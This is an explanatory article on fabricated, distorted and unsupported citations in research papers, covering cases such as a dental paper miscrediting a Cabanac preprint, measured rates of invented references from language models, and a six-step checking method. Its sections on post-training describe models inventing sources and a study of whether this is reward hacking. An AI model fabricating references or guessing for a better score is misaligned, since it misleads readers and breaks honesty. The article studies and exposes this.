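# Fabricated references and the reliability of the AI research literature

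## What references do and how they fail

A reference in a scholarly work identifies another work that the authors drew on. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes write references to works that do not exist or get the details of real works wrong. Since 2023, a growing number of these errors, which researchers often call hallucinated citations, have appeared in published papers. A case from early 2026 shows how many errors a single reference can contain.

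Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, works on ways to spot fabricated papers. Google Scholar notified him that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited one of his publications, but he did not recognise the reference as his own, according to *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026). The dental paper, *Prompt-Driven ChatGPT Carbon Calculator for Dental Practices* (Duane, Ashley and Larkin, 2026), tested whether ChatGPT can estimate a dental practice's carbon footprint. Its eleventh reference listed Cabanac and his two real co-authors, the right year, most of a real title, and the journal *Nature*.

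*Nature* never published such an article. The real work is *Tortured phrases* (2021), a preprint by Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, who never published it formally. A preprint is a manuscript that authors post online without waiting for a journal to assess it. The identifier printed in the dental paper did not lead to their preprint either.

Even with the journal name corrected, the reference would not support the statement it was attached to. Duane and colleagues warned that ChatGPT can fabricate sources, and in the next paragraph they cited the preprint for the statement that ChatGPT may overlook less-cited datasets or leave out whole categories of environmental information. The preprint is dated 12 July 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It is about strange wording in computer-science papers, such as "counterfeit consciousness" instead of "artificial intelligence".

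Cabanac reported the reference on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers, and in March the journal changed it to cite the preprint. Duane told Naddaf and Quill that ChatGPT had helped to identify possible references and that the authors had checked them all. Duane called this one "a corrupted citation, originating from an LLM [large language model] suggestion", and said it had slipped in during drafting and did not affect the conclusions. The reference now leads to a real document, but unless the journal also rewrote the sentence citing it, the document does not support that sentence.

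### What a reference is for

The most basic use of a reference is to let a reader check a claim. Someone who doubts a sentence can find the cited work, read it, and see whether the author reported it accurately. *Micropublications*, a proposal for describing scientific arguments in a form that computers can process, uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's term "backing" for the document cited in support of a claim. The author's sentence summarizes that backing. If the summary distorts the document, or the document doesn't exist, the claim may still be true, but the citation no longer gives the reader a reason to believe it.

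References also give credit. Baethge and Jergas note in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (2025) that the best-known measures of scholarly achievement, such as the impact factor for journals and the h-index for individuals, are based on citation counts. A reference that names the wrong author takes credit from one person and gives it to another, or to nobody.

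References also link papers into a network. *CiTO, the Citation Typing Ontology* presents a scheme for publishing citations as data and describes how software can build this network by combining papers' reference lists. Readers follow the network back to find where an idea came from and forward to find who has used it since, so a bad reference can mislead people who never read the paper that contains it.

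### Identifiers, databases and review

A reference to a journal article normally gives the authors, year, title, journal, volume and pages. Most recent articles also have a DOI (digital object identifier), a unique string that a publisher or preprint repository assigns to a work. It starts with a prefix for the organisation that registered it (10.1016 for many Elsevier journals), followed by a slash and a suffix for the work. A reader who enters the DOI into a lookup service should reach the page for that work, even if the publisher has since moved it.

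These details overlap a good deal. A reader can usually find an article from its title alone, its DOI alone, or its journal, volume and first page. The overlap also helps expose errors, because the details should all identify the same work. If the title belongs to one work and the DOI to another, the reference contains a mistake, and a reader can discover it without knowing the subject.

People make such comparisons using records in several large databases. Crossref, a non-profit organisation, registers DOIs for publishers and stores the details they supply, often including full reference lists. OpenAlex is a free catalogue that merges Crossref's records with material from other sources. Semantic Scholar, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Google Scholar gather papers from publishers and the wider web and use software to extract the references. None of the four covers everything, so a missing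 entry does not prove that a work does not exist. Some records are based only on other papers' reference lists, so finding an entry does not always prove that the work is real.

Before publication, most journals and conferences send a paper through peer review, in which other researchers in the field judge the work and advise whether to accept it. Editors or conference chairs can also reject a submission on grounds that do not depend on those scientific reviews, which is called desk rejection. Reviewers concentrate on methods and results and seldom look up every item in a bibliography, so a reference that looks right can get past all of them.

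### Three kinds of failure

An **invented reference** is a reference to a work that does not exist, whatever produced it. In November 2025 the *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* published a paper criticising PubPeer and similar sites as open to misuse. The paper cited an article that Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of the retraction-tracking news site Retraction Watch, had supposedly written but had not, according to the site's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025). The entry looked ordinary. It had a title about a new kind of research watchdog and was placed in *Nature* in 2019, with a volume, a page and a DOI, as shown in *Do you notice anything unusual or potentially problematic with this reference list?*, a web page that reproduces part of the bibliography. That page lists the entries on either side as non-existent too.

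Many invented references combine pieces of several real works. Joe Shockman, who runs the reference-checking company Grounded AI, calls them "Frankenstein" citations. Naddaf and Quill examine one that credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with a 2022 review of single-session mental health interventions in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. No such article exists, but nearly every part of the reference passes a check on its own. Schleider has published on that topic, the other two have published with Schleider, and the title reuses words from their real titles. The journal exists, volume 18 is plausible for 2022, and the page range is plausible for the volume. The DOI starts like the journal's real DOIs but leads nowhere.

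People were citing non-existent works well before chatbots existed. Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, traced an article called "The art of writing a scientific article", supposedly by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, to Elsevier, which had made it up to show authors how to format a reference. By October 2017 the Web of Science, a commercial citation database, listed 398 papers citing it, nearly 90% of them in conference proceedings. Harzing's explanation, which fits most of the cases, is that authors typed their papers over conference templates that included the example and didn't delete it. But Harzing was able to open 12 of the 20 most-cited papers on the list, and eight of them cited the phantom article to support a statement on an unrelated subject. Harzing suspected a mixture of numbered references, which make mistakes harder to see, and faulty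 typesetting software. In November 2019 Harzing updated the count to more than 500.

A **distorted reference** points to a real work but gets something substantive about its identity wrong, such as the authors or the title. Minor errors, such as a misspelled name or a wrong page number, do not count. The dental paper's reference to Cabanac is distorted because it clearly refers to one real preprint but gives the wrong journal and a bad DOI.

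Distortion is an old problem. In 1887 the Czech pathologist Jaroslav Hlava published *O úplavici* ("On dysentery"). Kartulis, in an abstract of the paper, mistook the title for the author's name. Other writers copied the mistake for years, crediting Hlava's experiments on cats to a non-existent "O. Uplavici", until the parasitologist Clifford Dobell corrected the error in 1938. Anyone who opened the original would have seen the mistake, so presumably many of the people citing it had not opened it.

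Readers cannot always tell an invented reference from a distorted one. In the preprint that the dental paper misplaced, Cabanac and colleagues describe an article on blockchain finance that had been online since November 2020. One of its references includes an author named "Gauche" and the phrase "counterfeit neural organization", and the links in the reference list are broken or lead to unrelated publications. Software produces this phrase when it swaps synonyms into "artificial neural network", and Cabanac and colleagues could reproduce similar phrases with Spinbot, a free rewriting website that dates back to at least 2011. The entries may have started as real references, but no reader could recover them, and Cabanac and colleagues call them "non-existent or unidentifiable".

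An **unsupported citation** refers to a real work and gives its details correctly, but the work does not say what the author cites it for. An early study of medical journals found authors asserting that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and citing sources that never mention the syndrome. Baethge and Jergas, who retell that example, pooled 46 studies covering about 32,000 citations in medicine. They estimate that 16.9% of citations were wrong in some way and that 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source. The rest were mostly smaller errors, such as writing "42 patients" when the source reported 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Individual studies differ widely, and Baethge and Jergas advise against relying on the exact figures. But the citations date from 1984 to 2022, and the error rate neither rose nor fell over that time, so chatbots cannot be the explanation.

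Unsupported citations can also accumulate. In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) traced two familiar figures, that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and takes 70% of its fresh water, through nearly 3,700 documents. At least six documents cite a 2014 United Nations report directly for the 40% figure, which the report does not contain. Puy and colleagues found that about 80% of the citation chains for the crop figure, and 60% for the water figure, end in a document that either gives the number without data or a source, or does not contain it. Only about 1.5% of the documents that others cite for these numbers offer original data. Checking that every reference exists would not have caught any of these problems.

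### What one invented reference shows

An invented reference shows that the authors cited something none of them had read, since the work does not exist. It also shows that whoever handled the manuscript afterwards either did not look up the reference or did not act on what they found. Readers therefore have reason to check the paper's other references before relying on them.

How much a fabricated reference shows about the rest of a paper depends on how it got there and how many others there are. A leftover formatting example suggests poor proofreading and not much else. By contrast, Retraction Watch reported that 12 of the 14 references in a *Digestive Diseases and Sciences* article on mental health after bowel surgery did not exist, which left readers almost no literature to consult. The author said that the list had gone in by mistake and supplied a second one, which contained more non-existent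 works, and then a third with real ones. Sometimes an invented reference is a sign that the whole paper is fake, perhaps the product of a paper mill, a business that sells authorship.

The dental paper's main result comes from comparing ChatGPT with a spreadsheet and does not depend on reference 11. Given a structured prompt, ChatGPT estimated a mock practice's annual emissions at 32.86 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and the spreadsheet gave 32,850 kilograms. Anyone can repeat that comparison, so Duane's statement that the conclusions were unaffected is believable. The assurance that the authors had verified ChatGPT's suggestions is harder to accept for reference 11, since one look at the preprint would have shown that it was not in *Nature*.

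Editors and researchers disagree about what should happen to papers with fabricated references. Cabanac likens such a paper to a plane flying with non-existent bolts and thinks it has no place in the literature. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two leading medical journals, argue for retraction because authors are responsible for everything in a paper. Chris Graf, research-integrity director at the publisher Springer Nature, told Naddaf and Quill that a correction is enough when authors can document how the error arose, for instance through a translation tool, and can show that the rest of the paper is reliable. He added that such references more often reflect broader problems with the content. These views mostly concern whether readers can still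 trust the authors, and a journal could retract a paper on that basis without anyone having shown that a result is wrong.

When a paper's references are its data, an invented reference may change the findings. A literature review draws its conclusions from the works it lists, and a bibliometric study counts them. David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini, who study research ethics, argue that citing a non-existent work in such a paper is data fabrication if the citation directly supports the findings.

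## How language models come to invent and distort references

Language models often produce references like the dental paper's reference to Cabanac, with some details right and others wrong, because of the way they write.

### Writing a reference from memory

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, usually one of the most probable, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Before release, the developer trains the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the tokens that actually come next get high probabilities. Those numbers hold a lot of information about publications, but not as a separate record for each work.

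The non-existent review by Schleider, Abel and Weisz illustrates how this can go wrong, although nobody recorded how that reference was produced. Suppose someone asks for a source on single-session mental health interventions. Schleider's name is a probable start because it often appears near that topic. Her name makes those of her regular co-authors probable, and then words from their real titles. The *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* suits a review on the subject, and for that journal the year 2022 makes volume 18 probable. The text so far doesn't help predict the page numbers or the end of the DOI, so the model produces digits in the right format. Nothing in this process checks the result against a list of real publications.

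Language models learn the layout of a reference easily because millions of references share it. The facts in a reference are harder to learn because each belongs to one work and may occur only a few times in the training text. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) describes an early test that showed this difference. In April 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and looked up all 636 references. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were to works that did not exist. Yet every reference was in APA style, apart from slips such as wrong capital letters, and only 2% of the invented articles named a journal that does not exist. GPT-3.5 got the volume, issue or page numbers wrong in 34% of its references to real articles and chapters, but it got titles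 wrong in only 6% of its references to real works.

Much newer models have a similar weakness with co-authors. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 7,581 generated references that named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it. The journal was right in 97.1% of them and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. Typically the first author was correct and the others were made up. One likely reason is that papers that cite a work often shorten its author list to the first author and "et al.", so the other names appear near the title much less often.

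Prediction alone can produce correct references. If a reference occurs thousands of times in the training text, the correct token is the most probable one at every step, so the model reproduces the whole reference. Walters and Wilder doubted that prediction alone could explain their results, since one might then expect every reference to be wrong. They suggested that ChatGPT might be recognising references and trying to copy them, but correct references don't require a separate process.

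Results from repeated requests support this explanation, since a model gives a well-learned reference the same way each time, while its guesses vary. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) put the same requests to ten models three times each. References that a model gave in only one of the three runs matched a database record 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those it gave at least twice.

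In Naser's data, distortion also appears to be more common than outright invention. Naser scored each reference from 0 to 100 on how well it matched a real work and counted everything below 80 as hallucinated, which gave rates of 11.4% to 56.8% for the ten models. But 58.3% of the failures scored between 65 and 79, and when Naser checked 75 of these with a web search, 71 were real. Counting every reference in that band as real lowers the range to 9.3–23.8%. Only 6.0% of the failures resembled no indexed publication.

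### Why rarely cited works fail most

If accuracy depends on repetition, models should do worse on subjects with less literature. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) tested this within one field. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews with at least 20 references each, two each on major depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, the least studied of the three. The model invented 6% of the references on depression, 28% on binge eating and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. Of the 33 DOIs it attached to invented references, 21 worked but led to unrelated papers.

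With one review per topic and 176 references in all, the exact percentages don't mean much. The quota of 20 references may also have contributed, since it is harder to meet with real references when there is less to cite. One review of each disorder was about digital treatments, and Linardon and colleagues note that only about a dozen trials had tested these for binge eating, compared with more than 100 for depression. In the binge eating review, 46% of the references were invented.

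A far larger experiment had similar results. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, asked 13 models for 375,440 references in 40 fields of computer science and extracted 331,809 from the answers. On average the models invented 28.8% of references in computational linguistics and 80.2% in digital libraries, a much smaller field. The rate also rose with the publication year given in the reference, from 27.6% for 2000 to 98.8% for 2025. Recent papers have had little time to collect citations, and some appeared after a model's training data ended. Naser found a similar effect in all ten models, which did worse when the wording of the request was changed from "seminal and foundational" work to "recent and influential" work.

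This also skews the real references. In Naser's test, the real works suggested by each model had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model, while a typical paper in those fields has between 50 and 100. Between 77% and 92% of the suggested works were free to read, compared with about half of the literature. GPT-5-mini, which had the fewest failures, was also among the models most skewed towards famous papers, so some of its accuracy may come from suggesting widely cited works. An author who deletes the invented references from a model's list still has a list tilted towards well-known papers.

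### The statistical floor on errors

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) gave references to non-existent articles as an example of a wider problem and proved a lower limit on how often that problem should occur. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the proof to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". The argument concerns arbitrary facts, which no one could work out from a pattern. Their example is a person's birthday, and the page number on which a journal article starts is much the same.

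Suppose that 20% of the statements in the training text about articles' first pages concern an article that comes up only once. Alan Turing devised a method that uses this share to estimate how often the next such statement would concern an article that has not come up at all. If a sample contains many items that appear only once, it has probably missed many more. The model has no information about the missing articles, so any page number it produces for them will almost certainly be wrong. It should therefore make errors on at least about 20% of facts about first pages, even if every statement in the training text was true.

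The exact result is that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, *m* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and *N* is the number of training examples. For page numbers *m* is large, and with a billion examples the third term is only about half a percentage point, so neither lowers the floor much. The last term, *δ*, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text. Ordinary training pushes *δ* towards zero, because when *δ* is large, rescaling the model's predictions could alone improve them.

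This floor applies to a model after its first stage of training, and developers can get below it. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no such errors. The theory also fits references only in part. A title gives strong hints about the journal and approximate year, so those details are not arbitrary, but page numbers, DOIs and co-authors' names nearly are. Most of the errors in the tests described above were in those less predictable details.

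### Grading that rewards guesses

After the first stage, developers train the model further to follow instructions and give useful answers, a step called post-training. This could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore scores 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

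"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a required level of confidence in each question and penalising errors to match. If the required level is 90%, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right is worth −6 points on average. Guessing raises the expected score under present scoring, but that doesn't show that developers' efforts to score well cause models to invent references.

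In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested 12 versions of openly available models, covering the original "base" models and three later stages of post-training. The 900 test questions covered well-known works, obscure real works, and cases with no correct source, in equal numbers. Asking for at least two citations raised the share of answers with at least one invented reference or unsupported citation from 34% to 74% in post-trained models. In base models the share fell from 9% to below 1%, but these models seldom cite anything, so the low figure does not show that their citations are reliable. Asking for a long answer without mentioning sources had a much weaker effect.

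These results are compatible with the incentive argument, but Naboulsi's more specific prediction, that post-training would raise the rate most for obscure real works, failed. The rate rose about as much for well-known ones. Most of the increase came in the first step of post-training, when models learn to imitate sample answers, before any training on which answers people prefer. That timing fits a simpler explanation, which Naboulsi also allows, that the models learned to do what the user asks, including supplying references they don't have. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven", and settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

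The wording of a request can also make models cite less often. When Naboulsi wrote in the prompt that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, 32% of answers included at least one citation, compared with 68% for a neutral prompt.

### What search changes

With search, a model writes a query, and the software runs it and adds the results to the text the model is continuing. The model can then copy a title from the results instead of reconstructing one from training, so it rarely invents references. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models chose about ten references from a set of papers shown to them. At most 1.2% of any model's references fell outside the set.

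A search tool helps only if the model uses it. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on questions about Thai law and checked every section they cited against the statute book. With a search tool available, the 13 proprietary models and two DeepSeek models invented almost none of the sections they cited, while Qwen3-8B invented 19.2% and a group of small Thai models invented between 2.0% and 23.8%. Qwen3-8B and the small Thai models seldom or never called the tool, so they were still citing from memory.

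Models can get the details of a reference wrong even after a search. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for a BibTeX entry for each, a format many researchers use to store references. Search was on for every request. The models got 83.6% of the fields right but only 50.9% of the entries completely right. In some entries the authors, title and venue were all wrong, as if the model had substituted another paper. In others a single field was wrong. If a search result doesn't include the volume or page numbers, the model may guess them. It can also merge two versions of a paper, for instance by giving a preprint's year with the journal's name.

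Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones. Rao and Callison-Burch take this as a sign that models rely on memory even when they can search. But part of the gap probably arose because search engines had not yet indexed the newest papers. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for those published in 2025 to 34.6% for those from 2026, even though both groups came out after its reported knowledge cutoff of October 2024. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute that fall to the delay in indexing.

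Connecting the model to a proper bibliographic database helps, but *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model may still corrupt the data while processing the results. A model may also corrupt a correct reference list when an author asks it only to change the citation style, because it generates the whole list again rather than rearranging the existing words. Any token may come out differently, so a rare surname can turn into a common one. The closest measurement is from Rao and Callison-Burch, who had models revise their entries using records from a lookup tool. The share of completely correct entries rose to 78.3%, but 0.8% of the revisions made something worse, compared with 4.8% when the models searched and revised in a single step.

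Deep research agents run many searches and write a long report with links. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links from two such agents and eight simpler models with search. They counted a link as invented if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links were dead and 3% to 13% counted as invented. Overall, 10.7% of the agents' links counted as invented, compared with 4.8% for the simpler models.

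That comparison reflects Google's agent more than agents in general, because Google's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links. It invented 13.3% of its links, while OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight simpler models. These percentages are not comparable with rates of invented references, because an invented link may accompany a real work and the archive lacks some pages that did exist. In a further experiment, three models that could test their own links cut the share of dead ones to below 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, had the same tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

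### How the measured rates compare

The early studies, including Walters and Wilder's, are now mainly of historical interest. Another of them, *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (Chelli, Descamps and colleagues, 2024), tested whether two chatbots could reproduce the reference lists of systematic reviews, which aim to find every relevant study on a question. Rao and Callison-Burch report that only 16–20% of the DOIs in that test were right.

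Later tests of models without search give very different figures, depending on the task. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest share of invented references, at 14.2%, compared with 50.9% for GPT-5 and 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, the highest. In Naser's test, the smaller GPT-5-mini did best, well ahead of DeepSeek-V3.1. Xu and colleagues demanded 10, 20 or 30 references at a time, while Naser's models could give fewer. GPT-5-mini gave less than half as many as DeepSeek, which may have let it leave out the doubtful ones. Xu and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from switching search on, but they used a third-party service that may not have activated the models' full search tools.

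Topaz and colleagues tested the widest range of models, 26 released between March 2023 and May 2026. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it without search. Across all models, 55.4% of responses were invented references. The five models released in 2026 invented references in 35.3% of their responses, and only 31.8% of their responses were correct in every field checked. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invention, 10.2%, largely because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it invented 21.3% of the references.

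The task was hard because 50 of the 69 passages had appeared in print with an invented reference, and their authors may never have had a real source. The references the models invented bore little resemblance to the printed ones, so the models were apparently generating new references instead of repeating old ones. No comparable test of models released since May 2026 seems to have been published.

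In two smaller medical tests from 2026, the rate of fabricated references also varied widely with the setting. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* tested GPT-5.3, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3 on questions in neurocritical care, and 85 of their 300 references (28.3%) did not exist. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* tested the ordinary consumer version of ChatGPT on questions based on orthopaedic guidelines, and 195 of its 2,736 references (7.1%) did not exist. Fewer than half of the 2,736 were correct in every detail.

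### Why published papers contain fewer

Even 7% is far above any rate found in published papers. Xu and colleagues confirmed an invalid reference in only about 1% of papers at eight leading conferences. They describe the rates they measured for models as a controlled baseline, not an estimate of what happens in practice.

The two figures differ mainly because they describe different sets of references. In an experiment, the model supplies every reference, often without searching and without the option of giving fewer. In a real paper, most references come from the authors' own reading or from a database. Of the researchers Xu and colleagues surveyed, 72.6% said they mostly used Google Scholar's "Cite" button, and those who used AI tools mainly described using them to polish text. Authors also remove some invented references before submission, but not reliably. In the survey, 41.5% of the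 94 respondents admitted pasting in BibTeX entries without checking them, and 17.3% of the AI users said they cited AI-suggested papers without reading them.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly these factors shrink the rate. If one reference in 20 comes from a model's memory, the model invents 30% of those, and the authors catch 90% of the invented ones, then 0.15% of published references will be invented. At 40 references per paper, about 6% of papers would still contain an invented reference if no paper had more than one, and fewer would if the invented references clustered.

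## Checking a reference by hand

Authors removing a chatbot's mistakes and readers who doubt a published paper can follow the same six steps. The first four show whether the cited work exists and whether the reference describes it correctly, and the last two show whether the work supports the claim it is cited for.

1. Resolve the DOI. Enter it into the lookup service and compare the page it leads to with the reference. If the titles match, the work exists, though the reference may still name the wrong authors. A DOI that leads nowhere, or to a different work, shows only that the DOI is wrong. Most of the DOIs on Linardon's invented references led to real but unrelated papers. On the other hand, many of the broken DOIs that İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, found in surveys of AI research were probably correct in the paper, and the software reading the PDF had cut them short.

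2. Search for the exact title, in quotation marks, in Google Scholar and then in a general search engine. If nothing turns up, search for its distinctive words, since the title may contain a typing error. A result counts only if it leads to the work itself. Other papers that cite the title prove nothing, as the phantom article by "Van der Geer" showed. An empty search makes a reference doubtful, but the work may simply be missing from the index.

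3. Compare the author list with the first page of the work, because database records contain mistakes too. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, examined 828 references in computing education papers whose authors seemed not to match the cited work. In 229 of them the printed reference was fine and only the database's copy of it was faulty. Where the authors really were wrong, the usual fault was a missing name, which is easy to explain as carelessness. Names of people who had nothing to do with the work are much more suspicious.

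4. Look in the journal's or conference's own contents for that year. This is the best evidence that a work does not exist, because a table of contents lists everything in the issue and a search engine may not. If another article occupies the stated pages and the title appears nowhere in that year's contents, the journal did not publish it that year. The work may still exist somewhere else, like the preprint that the dental paper placed in *Nature*.

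5. Open the work. Check that it is the version the author cited and that nobody has retracted it. An abstract isn't enough, since it leaves out most of the results and nearly all of the qualifications. If the full text is behind a paywall and no library or author can supply it, the reader can conclude that the work exists but not that it supports anything.

6. Find the passage that should support the claim. Searching the text for a number or an unusual term is quickest, but the surrounding paragraphs may limit what the passage means. If the passage only cites another work, the evidence is in that other work. If a full reading turns up nothing that supports the claim, the citation is unsupported.

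Asking a chatbot whether a reference is real is a poor substitute for checking it by hand. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models to classify 50 valid and 50 invalid references, and the models averaged 38% correct, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The best model scored 56% by rejecting nearly everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references. The search tools may not have been working properly in that test, so a current chatbot with search could do better. Even so, the useful part of its answer is a link the reader can open.

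### Two worked examples

Denny and colleagues print several bad references exactly as they appeared in conference papers. One, from 2025, cites "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study" by "Andrew et al. Luxton-Reilly". It lists the paper on pages 36–42 of the proceedings of the 2020 SIGCSE Technical Symposium, a large computing education conference.

The reference has no DOI, so the check starts with the title, and searches for it find nothing. The author's name has "et al." in the middle, which is odd but could be a software fault. Andrew Luxton-Reilly is a real researcher in this field and one of Denny's co-authors. The proceedings are also real, but no article in them starts on page 36. At that point the reader can conclude that the reference is invented and doesn't support the sentence that cites it.

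Denny and colleagues classed a reference as hallucinated only if repeated searches found no matching publication record and some detail in the reference was also demonstrably false. Of the 464 suspicious references they started with, only 30 met that standard.

Another of their examples cites "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be", from the 2023 symposium, and credits it to David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox. The DOI works and leads to a paper with that title at that conference, so anyone who stopped after the first two steps would accept the reference. But the paper has different authors. The three named are all prominent in the field, and they published nothing together in 2023. This is a distorted reference. The reader can still find the paper and check the claim, but the reference credits the wrong people.

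Researchers differ on where an error becomes a fabrication. Naboulsi counts a wrong year or venue as a minor error, but counts a real title with another work's authors as a fabrication because no such work exists. Denny and colleagues also include these mixtures in their 30 hallucinated references. Thirteen of the 30 matched no real work and the other 17 joined a real title to at least some false author names, so a study that counted only non-existent titles would have reported 13.

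### Works that are hard to find

Some real works fail the early steps. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked by hand at references their software could not match. The match had usually failed because the source was not an academic work or because the software had misread the title.

Translation causes a similar problem. An author writing in English may translate the title of a Czech or Chinese article, and a search for the English words may not find the original. A search for "On dysentery" could easily miss Hlava's *O úplavici*. The year, volume and page numbers stay the same, so the journal's contents list is a better place to look.

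A preprint's title can change. İlter's own paper was first posted in January 2026 as "The 17% Gap: Quantifying Epistemic Decay in AI-Assisted Survey Papers" and is now called "Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?". A reference with either title is genuine, and the preprint's identifier leads to both versions. The reader should still open the version the author cited, because the findings may have changed along with the title. A work can also exist as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article with different years. Rao and Callison-Burch accept all of these as correct versions of one work, but the details in a reference should all come from the same version.

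Books often have no DOI, and library catalogues cover them better than Google Scholar does. New editions change the year and page numbers, and sometimes the publisher. Confirming that a book exists is fairly easy, but finding the supporting passage in a 400-page book may be nearly impossible without a page number.

Web pages disappear, so a dead link is only weak evidence that a reference was invented. The reader should look for an archived copy in the Wayback Machine, though a missing copy doesn't prove that the page never existed.

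Writing on AI risk relies heavily on sources of this kind, including posts on forums such as LessWrong, reports from research institutes, and system cards, in which AI companies describe a new model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Few of these have DOIs, and academic databases cover them poorly. İlter's software could neither confirm nor reject 32.3% of the references in 50 surveys of AI research, and İlter points out that many legitimate references in the field are to blogs, technical reports and code repositories.

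A reader can check a reference to a forum post by searching the forum itself. The author may use a pseudonym, may have posted the same text on two forums, and may have edited it since. Some posts also appear as papers. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), a much-cited work on how AI systems could acquire unintended goals, is both a series of forum posts and a preprint. System cards are easy to confuse with one another because a company gives the cards for successive models nearly identical titles and may revise a card after release. The model name and date identify a card more reliably than the wording of its title.

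Reports from institutes and committees are hard to check because papers credit them to different authors. Denny and colleagues found one curriculum report listed under "CC Taskforce" in one paper and under four people's names in another, and both references were acceptable. Reports like this accounted for 150 of their 828 suspicious cases.

A website has no equivalent of a journal's table of contents, so a reader can seldom prove that a forum post or report never existed. Unless some other detail is clearly false, the reader can conclude only that the reference is unmatched. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026), which describes a reference-checking program, advises editors to check flagged references by hand before acting and not to treat bibliographic errors as evidence of intentional misconduct.

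### How often real sources fail to support the claim

The best figures on unsupported citations come from medicine, where researchers have compared papers with their sources since the 1980s. Jergas and Baethge (2015) pooled these studies in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* and found that 25.4% of citations were wrong in some way and 11.9% had major errors. Their 2025 update lowered those estimates to 16.9% and 8.0%.

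The difference comes from how researchers count errors, not from authors becoming more careful. Suppose a paper cites one source three times and misreports it once. One in three of those citing statements is wrong, but dividing errors by references gives an error rate of 100%. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, showed that the studies had found 24.1 errors for every 100 references, but only 14.5% of the citing statements were wrong. When Baethge and Jergas applied their new method to the 28 studies from 2015, the old rate fell to 17.0%, almost exactly the current one.

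The true rate may be a little higher than 16.9%. For 22 of the 46 studies, Baethge and Jergas had to estimate how many citing statements there were, and those studies averaged 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for the rest. The studies also vary so much that a new one could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. Applying the average to another field, let alone to a single paper, would be a mistake.

These errors are often important. In an earlier study of citations to psychiatric articles, Baethge judged 21% of the incorrect citations to be highly important to the citing paper's message, 74% moderately important, and 5% negligible.

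The 16.9% also includes secondary citations, which made up 5.3% of citations in the studies that counted them. In a secondary citation, an author cites a work, such as a review article, for a finding first reported elsewhere. Many researchers count this as an error because the reader doesn't find the evidence in the cited work and the people who produced it get no credit. Secondary citations can also spread a review's mistakes without anyone noticing.

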